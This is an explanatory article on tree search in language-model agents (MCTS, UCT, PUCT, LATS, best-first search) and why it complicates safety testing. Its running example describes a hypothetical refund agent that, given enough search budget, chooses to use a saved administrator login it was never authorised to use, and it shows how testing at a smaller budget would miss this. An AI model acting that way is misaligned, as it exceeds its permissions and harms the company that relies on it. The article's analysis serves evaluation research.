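# Tree search in AI agents at inference time, and what it means for safety evaluation

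## What it means for an agent to search before it acts

A program that uses tree search works out where several possible actions lead, and what could follow each of them, before it commits to one. Chess programs have used tree search for decades. Since 2023, researchers have also built it into AI agents, which are programs where a language model takes actions such as clicking through a website, editing files or sending messages. The model has already been trained, and search does not change its weights (the numbers set during training). Search changes only how much computation goes into each decision and how the agent uses it.

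Some safety tests measure an AI system's capability, such as whether it could help someone break into a computer network. Others measure propensity, meaning how often a system does something when it is free to, such as getting round a rule. An agent that searches can perform better or behave differently than one that runs the same model without search, so test results for one may not apply to the other.

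### The agent loop

An agent is a language model in a loop with an environment, which might be a web browser, a company's order system or a folder of code. The model receives an observation and generates an action. The software around the model, which engineers call the scaffold, carries out the action and returns the result as the next observation. Anthropic's developer guide *How the agent loop works* describes the same cycle, in which the model evaluates the prompt, calls tools, receives the results and repeats. The scaffold also supplies the model's tools, its memory and any procedure for choosing actions, including search.

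In the widely used ReAct pattern, the model writes out some reasoning before it acts. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models*, write each step as a draw from a probability distribution,

$$a_i \sim p_\theta(x, o_{1\ldots i-1}, a_{1\ldots i-1}),$$

where *x* is the task, the *o*'s and *a*'s are the observations and actions so far, and *θ* stands for the fixed weights. Because the step is a draw, the same agent can do two different things from the same starting point.

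A single-pass agent samples one action per step and executes it. Its model may reason at length first, and the agent may later recover from a bad action, but the scaffold never has two candidate actions to compare.

Suppose a company asks its customer-service agent to get a refund issued. The agent can (A) file the standard form, (B) ask a supervisor, or (C) approve the refund itself, using an administrator login someone left saved on the machine. The form takes a few days, and the supervisor may say no. The login works immediately, but nobody gave the agent permission to use it. If the model nearly always generates A or B, and C only rarely, a single-pass agent will nearly always file the form or ask.

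### Several candidates, one commitment

The simplest searching agent looks one step ahead. In *Beyond State Consistency* (2026), a language model lists the *K* actions it rates most promising. A world model, which predicts how the environment will respond, then generates the likely result of each action. The language model reads all the actions with their predicted results and picks one action to execute in the environment. Each step takes *K* + 2 model calls, so an agent that considers five candidates makes seven calls, compared with one for an ordinary ReAct step.

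For the refund, the agent predicts three outcomes, which are a form in a queue, a message awaiting a reply, and a refund already paid. If it compares them only on whether the customer has the money, it chooses C, as long as C was among the candidates generated. Search therefore makes the agent much more likely to do C, even though the model is no more likely than before to generate C on any one draw.

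Most real tasks take more than one step, so a deeper search also considers what could follow each action. After filing the form, the agent could attach a receipt or check the queue, and each of those actions leads to a new situation. A search tree records these possibilities. Its nodes are situations, its branches are the actions that lead from one situation to the next, and its root is the situation the agent is actually in. To try a second branch, the search has to return the environment to an earlier situation, which is called backtracking. This is not always possible. For example, switching branches does not reverse a refund the agent has actually paid. Zhou and colleagues confine their method to tasks where backtracking is feasible.

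The language model is the proposer when it suggests actions, and the probability it gives an action before any search is that action's prior. The scorer rates situations or results. It can be a program such as a suite of software tests, a separate model trained to predict success, or the same language model prompted to judge. In search, these ratings, or rewards, affect only the current decision. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, contrast this with reinforcement learning, a form of training in which rewards alter the model's weights and so change its later behaviour too.

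A search also needs a budget that determines when it stops. The search budget can cap rounds of search, nodes, money, or tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 50 to 200 rounds as an example, while Wei and colleagues list 20 to 50 as typical for autonomous agents. A round can involve several model calls, so even 20 rounds takes many times as much computation as a single draw.

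### Four ways to spend computation on a trained model

Tree search is one use of inference-time compute, the computation that goes into running a trained model as opposed to training it. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, write the general case as

$$\hat{y} = \mathcal{F}(f_\theta, x; \mathbf{c}),$$

where $f_\theta$ is the model with its weights frozen, *x* the input and **c** the budget. Raise **c** and the output can change although the model has not. Most of what matters in practice sits inside the procedure $\mathcal{F}$, and very different procedures fit there.

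The model can reason for longer within one attempt, generating more intermediate text and perhaps catching some of its own mistakes before it takes one action. Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, describe standard chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its steps, as a single reasoning attempt with no mechanism for exploring alternatives. A long chain of reasoning may mention the saved login and weigh it against the form, but no software outside the model stores those alternatives, scores them or resets the environment to try them. Longer reasoning also doesn't always help. Niu and colleagues cite work in which accuracy rose and then fell as the reasoning grew, because early mistakes carried through.

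Another option is to make several complete, independent attempts and choose one. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* gives an everyday example in which a prompt has a coding agent explore three fixes in parallel copies of a project while a judge reviews them. The choice can also be made by majority vote. Evaluators often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. Niu and colleagues report that, in several fields where a program can check the answer, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of attempts. But pass@k does not measure whether an agent would pick a correct attempt, which in actual use it has to do with whatever selector it has.

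Tree search branches partway through a task. Suppose the refund agent has spent twenty steps finding the order and checking the receipt. Three independent attempts would each repeat those steps. A tree search does them once, branches at the choice between form, supervisor and login, scores the half-finished results, and uses the rest of the budget to continue the high-scoring branches. This helps when a half-finished result indicates how good the finished one will be. When it doesn't, Niu and colleagues warn, a noisy scorer discards promising branches, and the branching alone can exhaust the budget.

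In most tree searches, a fixed rule picks which node to work on next, but the model can also make that choice. In *TreeFlex*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026) train a model to choose which saved state to resume, without using a traversal rule or scoring each node. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies this kind of behaviour theoretically. In its setup, the model sees only its immediate surroundings in a hidden tree and has to learn from its own history when to explore and when to turn back.

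Tree search, repeated attempts and long reasoning overlap. A tree that branches only at the root and follows every branch to the end is hard to tell from a set of independent attempts, and any attempt or branch can contain long reasoning. The distinction still matters because much of the safety evidence comes from long reasoning and repeated attempts, and those findings may not hold for an agent that scores partial work and backtracks.

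### From computer Go to language models

Tree search came to language models from board games, especially Go. In principle, a program can find the best move by following every line of play to its end and working backwards. Go is far too large for that. *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* (Gelly, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2012) gives about 200 possible moves per turn, compared with 37 in chess, and about 300 turns per game, compared with 57. Chess programs get around the problem of size by stopping early and judging the position with a formula, for instance by counting the pieces. In Go, the best known formulas judged positions at beginner level.

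An alternative was to play a position out many times with random moves and average the results. Coulom (2006), in *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, combined this with a tree that grows one random game at a time. Moves that have done well are tried more often in later games, but every move keeps some chance of being tried, since one that looks poor at first may prove strong once the search finds the right follow-up. On a 9 × 9 board, Coulom's program, Crazy Stone, won 25% of its games against the program GNU Go with 4 minutes per game, 32% with 8 minutes and 36% with 16. The margins of error are between four and five points, so the overall rise is reliable but the smaller steps within it are uncertain. Coulom doubted that one search over the whole board would work at the full 19 × 19 size. Gelly and colleagues report that programs of this family reached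 strong amateur rank at that size within about six years.

Also in 2006, Kocsis and Szepesvári's *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* introduced a rule for dividing simulations among actions. It treats the actions at each node as a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. Playing the best machine so far improves the estimate of its payout, but the search also has to play the others in case one is better. The rule, UCT, adds a bonus to each action's average result, and the bonus is larger for actions the search has tried less often. Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that, for tasks of limited length with bounded rewards and a simulator to sample from, the probability of choosing a wrong action approaches zero as the number of simulations grows.

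DeepMind's AlphaGo added two neural networks to tree search. A policy network, which would be called a proposer in today's agents, gave each move a probability and so narrowed the search to likely moves. A value network, or scorer, estimated who would win. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016. Its successor AlphaGo Zero, which Google DeepMind (2017) trained from random play without human games, merged the two networks into one. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) then introduced AlphaZero, which extended the method to chess and shogi.

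AlphaGo Zero also provides an unusually clean measurement of what search adds. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues entered the trained network in a tournament in two forms with identical weights. One searched for five seconds before each move, and the other played whichever move the network rated most probable, without searching. The network alone had an Elo rating of 3,055, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Fan Hui (3,144). With search it reached 5,185, far above the version that had beaten Lee Sedol (3,739). A 200-point lead on the Elo scale means a 75% chance of winning. The usual formula turns the 2,130-point gap between the two forms into odds of roughly 200,000 to one, though nobody could confirm that number by playing.

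Go is admittedly well suited to search. The program has the exact rules, so it can look ahead to the exact position that a series of moves would produce, and the score at the end of a game is beyond dispute. But the gap between the network alone and the network with search was still that wide even though the network had already gained part of the benefit of search by being trained to imitate its choices.

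A language model processing a refund has no exact rules for predicting what its actions will lead to, and often no agreed final score. The first methods, from 2023, relied only on text the model generated. Tree of Thoughts, by Yao and colleagues, makes each node a partial solution, has the model rate the nodes, and explores them depth-first or breadth-first. Reasoning via Planning (RAP), by Hao and colleagues, uses Monte Carlo tree search, with the language model predicting the result of each step. Neither method can detect when the model is wrong about the world. Language Agent Tree Search, which Zhou and colleagues first circulated the same year, sends each candidate action to the environment and records the result before the scorer rates the action.

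The 2006 proof does not cover these systems in practice, because they sample only a handful of the possible actions and often rely on an estimated score. Ugadiarov and colleagues found that an AlphaZero-style search became less accurate on a set of school mathematics problems when they raised its budget past a moderate level.

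## Monte Carlo tree search over generated actions, step by step

Monte Carlo tree search runs in rounds called simulations. Each simulation follows one path down the tree, adds new actions where the path ends, scores the situation there, and records the score along the whole path. The next simulation uses those records to choose its path. The agent waits until the search budget runs out before committing to one of the actions at the root and carrying it out.

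### The four phases

For every action *a* in every situation *s*, the search stores four numbers. *LLM-Guided Monte Carlo Tree Search over Knowledge Graphs* (2026), which applies the method to explaining how drugs act on diseases, defines them in the usual way:

- *N*(*s*,*a*), the visit count, is how many simulations have gone through the action.
- *W*(*s*,*a*) is the sum of the scores those simulations brought back.
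- *Q*(*s*,*a*) is the average score, *W* divided by *N*.
- *P*(*s*,*a*) is the prior that the proposer gave the action.

Selection starts at the root. The search computes a score for each action from *Q*, *N* and often *P*, then follows the action with the highest score. It repeats this at each node until it reaches one where the proposer has not yet suggested any actions. The input is the whole tree, and the output is the node reached and the path to it. Selection requires only arithmetic on stored numbers, with no call to the language model.

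Expansion adds branches to that node. The proposer generates several candidate actions based on the task and everything that has happened on the path so far. The search adds each action to the tree with its prior and a visit count of zero.

Evaluation gives a situation a single number, usually between 0 and 1 or between −1 and 1. The early Go programs got this number by playing random moves to the end of the game. An agent can do something similar by continuing a branch until the task ends, but that takes a lot of compute. *GLIDE* (2026) notes that recent systems sometimes use a learned value function or a rule of thumb instead.

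For each action on the path, backup adds one to *N*, adds the new score to *W* and recalculates *Q*. A bad result four steps down therefore lowers the average of the root action that led to it, even if that action looked attractive at first.

In pseudocode, with *N*(*s*) for the number of visits to a node:

```
expand(root); N(root) = 1
repeat until the budget runs out:
    s = root; path = []
    while s has branches:                      # selection
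        a = action with the highest Q(s,a) + bonus(s,a)
        append (s,a) to path
        s = the situation that a leads to
    if the task is not over at s:
        expand(s)                              # expansion
    v = scorer(s)                              # evaluation
    N(s) = 1 if s is new, otherwise N(s) + 1
    for each (s,a) in path:                    # backup
        N(s) = N(s) + 1;  N(s,a) = N(s,a) + 1
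        W(s,a) = W(s,a) + v
        Q(s,a) = W(s,a) / N(s,a)
return the action at the root with the highest N
```

The last line returns the most visited action rather than the one with the best average. One lucky score can give an action a high average, but an action collects many visits only if its average stays high as the search keeps returning to it. *AlphaDDA* (2021) describes AlphaZero as choosing this way, and *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* applies the rule in AlphaZero's evaluation games. In training, AlphaZero instead drew its moves at random in proportion to their visit counts. The baseline that Ugadiarov and colleagues tested on language models also draws at random, with probabilities proportional to $N(s,a)^{1/\tau}$. A small *τ* makes the most visited action nearly certain, and a large one makes the probabilities more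 even.

### UCT and PUCT

The bonus in the selection step decides how the search divides its simulations. Under UCT, the rule that Kocsis and Szepesvári introduced, the search follows the action that maximises

$$Q(s,a) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}.$$

Here *N*(*s*) is the number of visits to the situation, *N*(*s*,*a*) is the number of those visits that took action *a*, ln is the natural logarithm, and *c* is a constant the developer sets. Each visit to an action shrinks that action's bonus and slightly raises the bonus of every other action. An action with no visits has an infinite bonus, so the search tries every action at a node once before repeating any.

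A large *c* spreads the simulations across more actions, and a small one concentrates them on the action that scores best so far. Zhou and colleagues set it to 1 in Language Agent Tree Search. On 100 questions that each required facts from several Wikipedia passages, their agent answered 63% correctly with *c* at 1 or 2, and 55% with *c* at 0.5. The gap is only eight questions, so it is weak evidence that 0.5 is too low.

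PUCT brings in the prior. The search follows the action that maximises

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

The symbols mean the same as before, and the prior *P*(*s*,*a*) now multiplies the bonus. *Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling* (2026) traces the rule to Rosin (2011) and adopts it because it steers exploration toward steps the model already rates as promising. Suppose a node has had 100 visits and *c* is 1. UCT gives any action with one visit a bonus of 2.15, while PUCT gives it 3.5 if its prior is 0.70 and 0.25 if its prior is 0.05. Unlike UCT, PUCT gives untried actions a finite bonus, so an action with a low prior can go unvisited for a long time.

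Published versions of PUCT differ in small ways. *AlphaDDA* uses the visit count of the parent node under the square root, as above. *Chess AI* (2021) uses the sum of the visits to its actions, which is zero at the first selection and makes every bonus zero there. *AlphaDDA* also holds *c* constant, whereas the original AlphaZero lets it rise slowly as the search goes on:

$$C(s) = \log\frac{1+N(s)+c_{\text{base}}}{c_{\text{base}}} + c_{\text{init}},$$

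where $c_{\text{base}}$ and $c_{\text{init}}$ are fixed settings. These look like details for programmers, but the refund example below shows that details of this size can change which action an agent takes.

### What is different from a board game

In Go, a position that is good for one player is bad for the other, so a line of play that wins only if the opponent blunders is worth little. The refund task has no opponent. If one path under an action succeeds, and the environment responds the same way every time, the agent can follow that path and ignore the ones that fail.

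This makes it reasonable to back up the best score found under an action instead of the average. *Agent Alpha* (Tang, Chen and Lan, 2026) did this for an agent that operates a desktop computer. With the same underlying model, the agent completed 64.27% of the tasks in the OSWorld benchmark when it backed up the maximum and 45.42% when it backed up the average. Wei and colleagues recommend the maximum for tasks with a reliable pass-or-fail check, such as code, and the average where scores vary a lot, as in mathematics. Later low scores don't reduce a maximum, so if the supervisor says yes in one simulation and no in the next three, the action keeps the score it got for the yes.

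The set of possible actions is also open-ended. The rules of chess determine every legal move, but the refund agent could write any message to any supervisor. The search considers only the few actions that the proposer generates, whereas *GLIDE* notes that the proof that UCT converges on the best action requires the search to keep trying every action without limit. Sampling also changes the priors. Ugadiarov and colleagues rescale the probabilities of the sampled actions to add up to 1. If the proposer generated only B and C for the refund, C's prior would rise from 0.05 to about 0.17.

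Developers have to choose what counts as one action. Ugadiarov and colleagues use a line of text, which makes the tree shallower than one built from single tokens but gives each node more possible branches. Tang and colleagues let one action include several clicks and keystrokes. On long tasks, bundles of five helped, but bundles of seven made the agent worse, probably because it committed to too many steps before seeing any result.

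Steps are also slow. During training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations in 40 milliseconds for chess and 200 milliseconds for Go. In one configuration, Tang and colleagues' agent ran at most 20 iterations, and the tasks it solved took almost 19 minutes on average. A rule designed for hundreds of fast visits has to work with a few dozen slow ones, so each average is based on very few scores.

Finally, there is often no sure sign that a task has succeeded. Koh, McAleer and colleagues point out in *Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (2024) that computer tasks lack the clear-cut rewards of games. The refund form takes days to process, so the search will probably end with only an estimate of whether the request worked. Running more simulations may only repeat that estimate.

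### The refund, worked by hand

Suppose the proposer has generated the refund agent's three options: the form (A), the supervisor (B) and the saved login (C). Their priors are 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. The scorer checks only whether the refund has been issued. It always returns 0.3 after A, 0.5 after B and 0.9 after C, regardless of what the agent does next. Suppose also that the agent can try all three options in a test copy of the order system.

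With *c* set to 1, the PUCT score of an action is

$$Q + P\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n},$$

where *n* is the number of visits to the action and *N* is the number of visits to the root. *N* includes the root's own first visit, so it is 1 when the first simulation starts. An action the search has not tried has a *Q* of 0.

In the first simulation, A scores 0.70, B 0.25 and C 0.05, so the search tries A and gets back 0.3. In the second, *N* is 2, and A scores 0.3 + 0.70 × 1.414 / 2 = 0.795. B has risen to 0.354 and C to 0.071, so the search tries A again. It keeps trying A until the sixth simulation, when A's score has fallen to 0.586 and B's has risen to 0.612. The search then tries B and gets back 0.5, and B's average is higher than A's from then on.

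The search alternates between the two actions for a while, and after 18 simulations each has nine visits. In the 19th, B scores 0.609 and A 0.605, so the search visits B. The visit counts are equal again after the 20th and 22nd simulations, and from the 23rd on B always has more.

All this time C has a score of 0.05 × √*N*, which grows slowly. At the 113th simulation it is 0.532 to three places, still just below the other two. At the 114th, the scores are

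$$\begin{aligned}
A&: 0.3 + 0.70 \times 10.677 / 33 = 0.526\\
B&: 0.5 + 0.25 \times 10.677 / 82 = 0.533\\
C&: 0 + 0.05 \times 10.677 / 1 = 0.534
\end{aligned}$$

and the search tries C for the first time. The scorer returns 0.9. C's score jumps to 1.168 in the next simulation, and the search then tries nothing else for almost 700 simulations. It goes back to A at the 806th.

| Simulations completed | Visits to A | Visits to B | Visits to C | Most visited action |
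|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | A, file the form |
| 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 | A, file the form |
| 19 | 9 | 10 | 0 | B, ask a supervisor |
| 50 | 19 | 31 | 0 | B, ask a supervisor |
| 100 | 29 | 71 | 0 | B, ask a supervisor |
| 114 | 32 | 81 | 1 | B, ask a supervisor |
| 150 | 32 | 81 | 37 | B, ask a supervisor |
| 195 | 32 | 81 | 82 | C, use the login |
| 200 | 32 | 81 | 87 | C, use the login |

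With a budget of 10 simulations, the agent files the form; with 100, it asks a supervisor; and with 200, it uses the login. The model, the priors and the scorer are the same in all three. Someone who tested this agent at 100 simulations would see it ask for permission every time and find no visit to C in the search tree.

The exact thresholds depend on choices that a developer might make without much thought, such as the rule for picking the final action. If the agent took the action with the best average instead of the most visits, it would use the login from the 114th simulation onwards, 81 simulations earlier.

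The starting value of *Q* matters even more. On a scale from 0 to 1, starting untried actions at 0 treats them as certain failures. If they start at 0.5 instead, the search tries C by the 12th simulation, and C has the most visits by the 18th. On a scale from −1 to 1, a starting value of 0 is already the midpoint.

UCT would put C in the lead even sooner. It ignores the priors, so it tries each of the three actions once. With *c* set to 1, it then gives the fourth simulation to C, which leads from then on. Under UCT, the model's low probability of suggesting C protects the customer's company only if it keeps C off the list of candidates.

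Fixing one of PUCT's known weaknesses has a similar effect. Ugadiarov and colleagues examined the trees behind wrong answers and found that the search had concentrated its visits on a few actions and neglected better ones, and that larger budgets made this worse. Their alternative, Sequential Halving, splits the budget into rounds and drops the worse half of the candidates after each one. With eight candidates and a budget of 24 simulations, each candidate would get one simulation in the first round, and the remaining four would get two each in the second. When they replaced Sequential Halving with PUCT at the root, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by 4.7 percentage points from 60.1%. In the refund example, if the search admitted all three actions, they would get equal attention in the first round. C's score of 0.9 would then far outweigh its low prior, so the better search algorithm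 would find the login almost immediately.

The numbers in this example are invented, and a real scorer would not return the same value every time. That noise would shift the crossover points between runs, but the dependence on the budget would remain, because PUCT selects an action to which the model assigns low probability only once *N* is large enough.

### Language Agent Tree Search

Language Agent Tree Search, from Zhou and colleagues, keeps the four phases and adds two operations. It selects branches with UCT, which doesn't use priors. By default it generates five actions at each expansion. The language model scores each action only after the agent has tried it, so a new branch starts with an estimate based on the action's result, instead of the 0 used in the refund calculation above. If C were among the five actions, the search would follow it first.

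The first added operation extends a branch from the selected node until it reaches an end state, such as a completed purchase. At each step, the agent generates, executes and scores actions, then follows the highest-scoring one. If the environment signals success, the whole search stops. Otherwise, the method uses the reward from the end state to update the averages back up the path. For programming tasks, where one action is a complete program, the method skips this operation and uses the share of tests passed as the reward.

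The second is reflection. When a branch fails, the language model reads the whole attempt and its reward, and writes a short account of what went wrong and what to do instead. The search stores this text with the failed attempt and adds both to the prompts of the proposer and the scorer in later rounds.

Reflection can change C's prior, which the refund table holds at 0.05 throughout. Suppose the environment treats a form waiting in a queue as a failure. The model might then write that the form is too slow and that the agent should look for a more direct way to issue the refund. With that reflection in its prompt, the proposer could well generate C more often than one time in twenty. If the reflection instead mentioned that the agent needs permission, the proposer could generate C less often.

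It is unclear how much reflection helps. When Zhou and colleagues removed reflection, accuracy on the 100 Wikipedia questions fell from 63% to 58%. It fell to 42% when they kept the tree but replaced selection and backup with a depth-first search, which follows one branch down before trying the next and drops branches with low scores. So most of the benefit seems to come from the search itself. In an online shopping environment, they found that the reflections were often too generic to be useful. The Wikipedia test also favored the method because the agent received feedback on whether each answer was right, while an agent processing a real refund may never learn that it has failed.

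*SYMPHONY* (Zhu, Tang and Yue, 2026) extends the idea to a group of different language models that take turns as the proposer. When a branch fails, one model writes the reflection and all of them receive it. Each model keeps a fixed number of reflections and discards the oldest to make room for new ones.

Shared reflections also undermine the common assumption behind UCT that scores from different simulations are independent samples. Tang and colleagues, whose agent also uses reflection, make this point about their own method. Once text from one branch shapes actions and scores in another, ten visits to an action no longer count as ten separate pieces of evidence.

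### Best-first search with a queue

Koh and colleagues built a simpler search for agents that use websites. It keeps a frontier, a queue of situations it has reached but not yet scored, and always takes the one with the highest priority next. It doesn't use visit counts, averages or an exploration bonus.

Four settings control the search. The depth *d* limits how many steps ahead it looks, and the branching factor *b* is the number of actions it tries from each situation. The budget *c* limits how many situations it scores before the agent has to commit (this *c* is not the constant in UCT and PUCT). The threshold *θ* is a score high enough to end the search early. The main experiments used *d* = 5, *b* = 5 and *c* = 20.

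Each round goes as follows:

1. Take the situation with the highest priority from the frontier, and return the website to that situation.
2. Score it. If this is the best score so far, remember the situation.
3. If the score is at least *θ*, or the search has now scored *c* situations, stop.
4. Otherwise, if the depth limit allows, generate *b* actions and carry out each one. Put the resulting situations in the frontier, with the score from step 2 as their priority.

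When the search stops, the agent goes to the best situation it has found, which may be several actions away. It then empties the frontier and starts a new search from there. AlphaZero, by contrast, plays a single move after each search.

Step 4 is odd because it queues new situations under their parent's score. Koh and colleagues did this to save time, since scoring each situation immediately would mean returning the website to an earlier state more often. The drawback is that the search cannot distinguish between siblings until it takes them out of the queue.

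In the refund example, this means the outcome can depend on the order of the queue. Suppose the starting situation scores 0.2, so A, B and C all enter the frontier with a priority of 0.2. If A comes out first, it scores 0.3, and everything after it enters the queue at 0.3, ahead of B and C. Since every situation after A also scores 0.3, the search uses up its remaining budget there and the agent files the form. If C comes out first, it scores 0.9. With *θ* at 0.9 or lower, the search ends there and the agent uses the login. If the starting situation scores 0.6 instead of 0.2, the search works through A, B and C until it finds C, whatever their order.

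Monte Carlo tree search would eventually leave A in the first of these cases, because the bonus for the neglected actions keeps growing. Best-first search has no such bonus, so it returns to a lower-priority branch only when nothing ahead of it remains in the queue. It also doesn't revise a score based on what it finds further down. If a page looks promising but every link on it leads to a dead end, the page keeps its high score, and the agent may still end up there when the budget runs out.

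## Where the candidate actions and their scores come from

The refund example began with three candidate actions that already had scores. A real agent has to generate the actions and score them, and the search can go wrong at either step.

### Sampling, merging and rejecting candidates

A language model writes one token at a time. It computes a number $z_i$ for every token it could write next, and the software turns these numbers into probabilities:

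$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

*T* is the temperature. At a temperature of 1, the model's probabilities are unchanged. A lower temperature shifts probability toward the most likely tokens, and a higher one evens the probabilities out. If each refund action were a single token, the saved login's probability would fall from 5% to about 0.5% at a temperature of 0.5 and rise to 14% at a temperature of 2. A search needs some randomness, because five draws at a temperature near zero would usually all give the same action.

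Koh and colleagues sample at a temperature of 1 and use nucleus sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. This removes some rare actions at the outset. In each situation, the model writes 20 outputs, each with reasoning followed by an action. The agent counts how often each action appears and tries the five most frequent.

An action with a 5% chance per draw has a 64% chance of appearing at least once in 20 draws. If the draws produce only three different actions, one appearance is enough to get an action into the tree. On a page with many plausible links, five other actions would probably appear more often, and it would be left out. Once an action is in the tree, the number of times it was drawn has no effect, because this search doesn't use priors.

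Counting identical actions misses duplicates that are written differently. Tang and colleagues point out that independent draws often repeat a few likely actions, so the tree grows without reaching new situations. Their agent generates candidates one after another and rejects any that does the same thing as an earlier one. For example, it treats clicks two pixels apart on the same download button as one action. A situation with only one sensible move then gets few branches, which leaves more of the search budget for situations with several.

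Another approach, used in *WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025), is to vary the prompt for each candidate, for instance by including more or less of the task's history or adding records of relevant past tasks. The agent also checks each action before executing it. It offers "go back" only if there is an earlier page, and it rejects clicks on disabled buttons and links to addresses that don't exist. When an action is rejected, the model gets feedback and tries again.

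Checking candidate actions seems to help more than varying them. Dihan and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 155 web tasks, adding their components one at a time to an agent that generated one action per step. Rejecting invalid actions raised the number of solved tasks from 76 to 83. Generating several candidates per step nearly tripled the number of actions, and the agent solved one task fewer. Merging equivalent actions then gained two tasks and varying the prompt gained one, which could easily be chance. When they added a plain tree search, the agent solved five fewer tasks. The full system solved 93, mostly because of a better rule for choosing which candidate to execute next.

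### How much work goes into one node

What counts as one action differs widely between systems. Koh and colleagues use a single browser command, such as a click or typed text. *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (Chen, White and colleagues, 2024) uses one line of Python or one clause of a database query. At the other extreme, a node can hold a complete program, and each action produces a revised version of it.

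Wei and colleagues describe a trade-off in step size. Smaller steps let the search correct its course more often and give more precise feedback, but they create more branches and require more computation. If an agent considers three options for each click in a 12-click task, there are 531,441 possible paths. If it instead considers three options for each block of four clicks, there are 27, but the search can no longer combine the first half of one block with the second half of another.

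The size of a node also affects how well a scorer can rate it. Half a program usually can't pass any of the tests that the whole program could. On a computer desktop, a necessary click may change nothing visible, so a model judging that click alone may rate it as pointless. This is one reason Tang and colleagues give for grouping several clicks and keystrokes into one node and scoring only the result.

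Small steps have a different advantage for the refund agent. If every click is a node, the scorer can rate the situation when the administrator page is open and the refund is still unpaid, whereas if a node is a whole attempt, the scorer gives its first rating only after the agent has used the login.

### A new candidate or a revision of an old one

Many tree searches generate a fixed number of candidates at each node. Misaki, Inoue and colleagues (2025) argue in *Wider or Deeper?* that this wastes a strength of language models, which can always produce another answer to the same prompt. In their method, Adaptive Branching Monte Carlo Tree Search (AB-MCTS), each node is a complete answer, such as a program, with a score between 0 and 1. Every node also has an extra branch for generating a new candidate. Taking that branch at the root produces a fresh program, while taking it at any other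 node produces a revision of that node's program, based on feedback such as failed tests.

AB-MCTS can mix repeated attempts with revisions because it chooses again at every node it passes through whether to take the extra branch. A search that always took that branch at the root would only make repeated attempts, and one that always revised its latest answer would produce a single chain of revisions.

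UCT can't make this choice, because the extra branch has no visits or scores of its own. AB-MCTS uses Thompson sampling instead. For each option, the search keeps a probability distribution over the score it might produce. It draws one random score from each distribution and picks the option with the highest draw. Options that have scored well are usually picked, but an option with few past scores has a wide distribution, so it is sometimes picked too.

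In one version, AB-MCTS-A, the search first decides between generating a new answer and continuing with the existing ones. Each option can have a Beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b* and a mean of *a*/(*a* + *b*). Both parameters start at 0.5, and a score of *r* adds *r* to *a* and 1 − *r* to *b*.

Suppose three fresh programs passed 10%, 20% and 20% of the tests, and two revisions passed 70% and 80%. For a fresh program, *a* is 1 and *b* is 3, so the mean is 0.25. For continuing, *a* is 2 and *b* is 1, so the mean is 0.67. The draw for continuing is higher 90% of the time, so the search would write a fresh program about once in ten rounds. If the next four revisions failed every test, the chance of continuing would drop to 58%.

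The other version, AB-MCTS-M, compares a new answer with each existing answer separately. It models the scores as

$$r = \alpha_j + \sigma_y\,\epsilon, \qquad \alpha_j = \mu_\alpha + \sigma_\alpha\,\epsilon_j.$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is the typical quality of answer *j* and all its revisions, $\mu_\alpha$ is the average quality across answers, and $\sigma_\alpha$ is how much quality varies between answers. $\sigma_y$ is how much scores vary among the revisions of one answer, and the *ε* terms are random noise. A new answer has no scores yet, so the search estimates its quality from the spread of the others. If the existing answers differ widely, a new one has a fair chance of scoring higher than all of them, and the search generates new ones more often.

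*Wider or Deeper?* appeared at NeurIPS 2025. On programming contest problems with GPT-4o, AB-MCTS-M did better than both repeated attempts and a standard tree search with five candidates per node, at every budget tested up to 128 model calls. With DeepSeek-V3, all the methods performed about equally until 64 calls, and then AB-MCTS-M pulled ahead. But on one of three machine learning competitions, it finished slightly behind repeated attempts.

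The programming problems come with public tests, which are used to score candidates during the search, and hidden tests, which are used to check the final answer. Misaki and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a reliable scorer, and that building one can be hard.

### A model as judge

Most website tasks have no such tests, and a common substitute is to have a language model judge the agent's progress. Koh and colleagues give GPT-4o the task, the screenshots so far, the actions taken and the address of the current page. GPT-4o reasons about them and outputs 1 if the agent has succeeded, 0.5 if it has not succeeded but is on the right track, and 0 if it has failed. The final score is the average of 20 such outputs.

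A single judgement can take only three values, so many pages would tie. One mistaken "success" would also give a page the top score. In an average of 20 judgements, one mistake changes the score by at most 0.05.

Koh and colleagues measured how much the scorer matters by changing it while keeping GPT-4o as the proposer. They used 200 tasks from VisualWebArena, a set of simulated websites.

| Scorer | Judgements averaged | Tasks solved |
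|---|---:|---:|
| None (no search) | – | 24.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 28.5% |
| LLaVA, a weaker open model | 20 | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 32.5% |
| GPT-4o | 20 | 37.0% |
| The benchmark's true reward | – | 43.5% |

Search with a single judgement solved eight more tasks than no search. Averaging 20 judgements solved another 17, so most of the gain from search depended on making the score less noisy. Using the true reward, which is the benchmark's own check of whether the task is complete, solved 13 more, even though it gives no credit for partial progress and so doesn't help the search choose between unfinished branches. Even with the true reward, the agent failed more than half the tasks, either because the right actions were not among the candidates or because the search, which looked no more than five steps ahead, never reached the goal.

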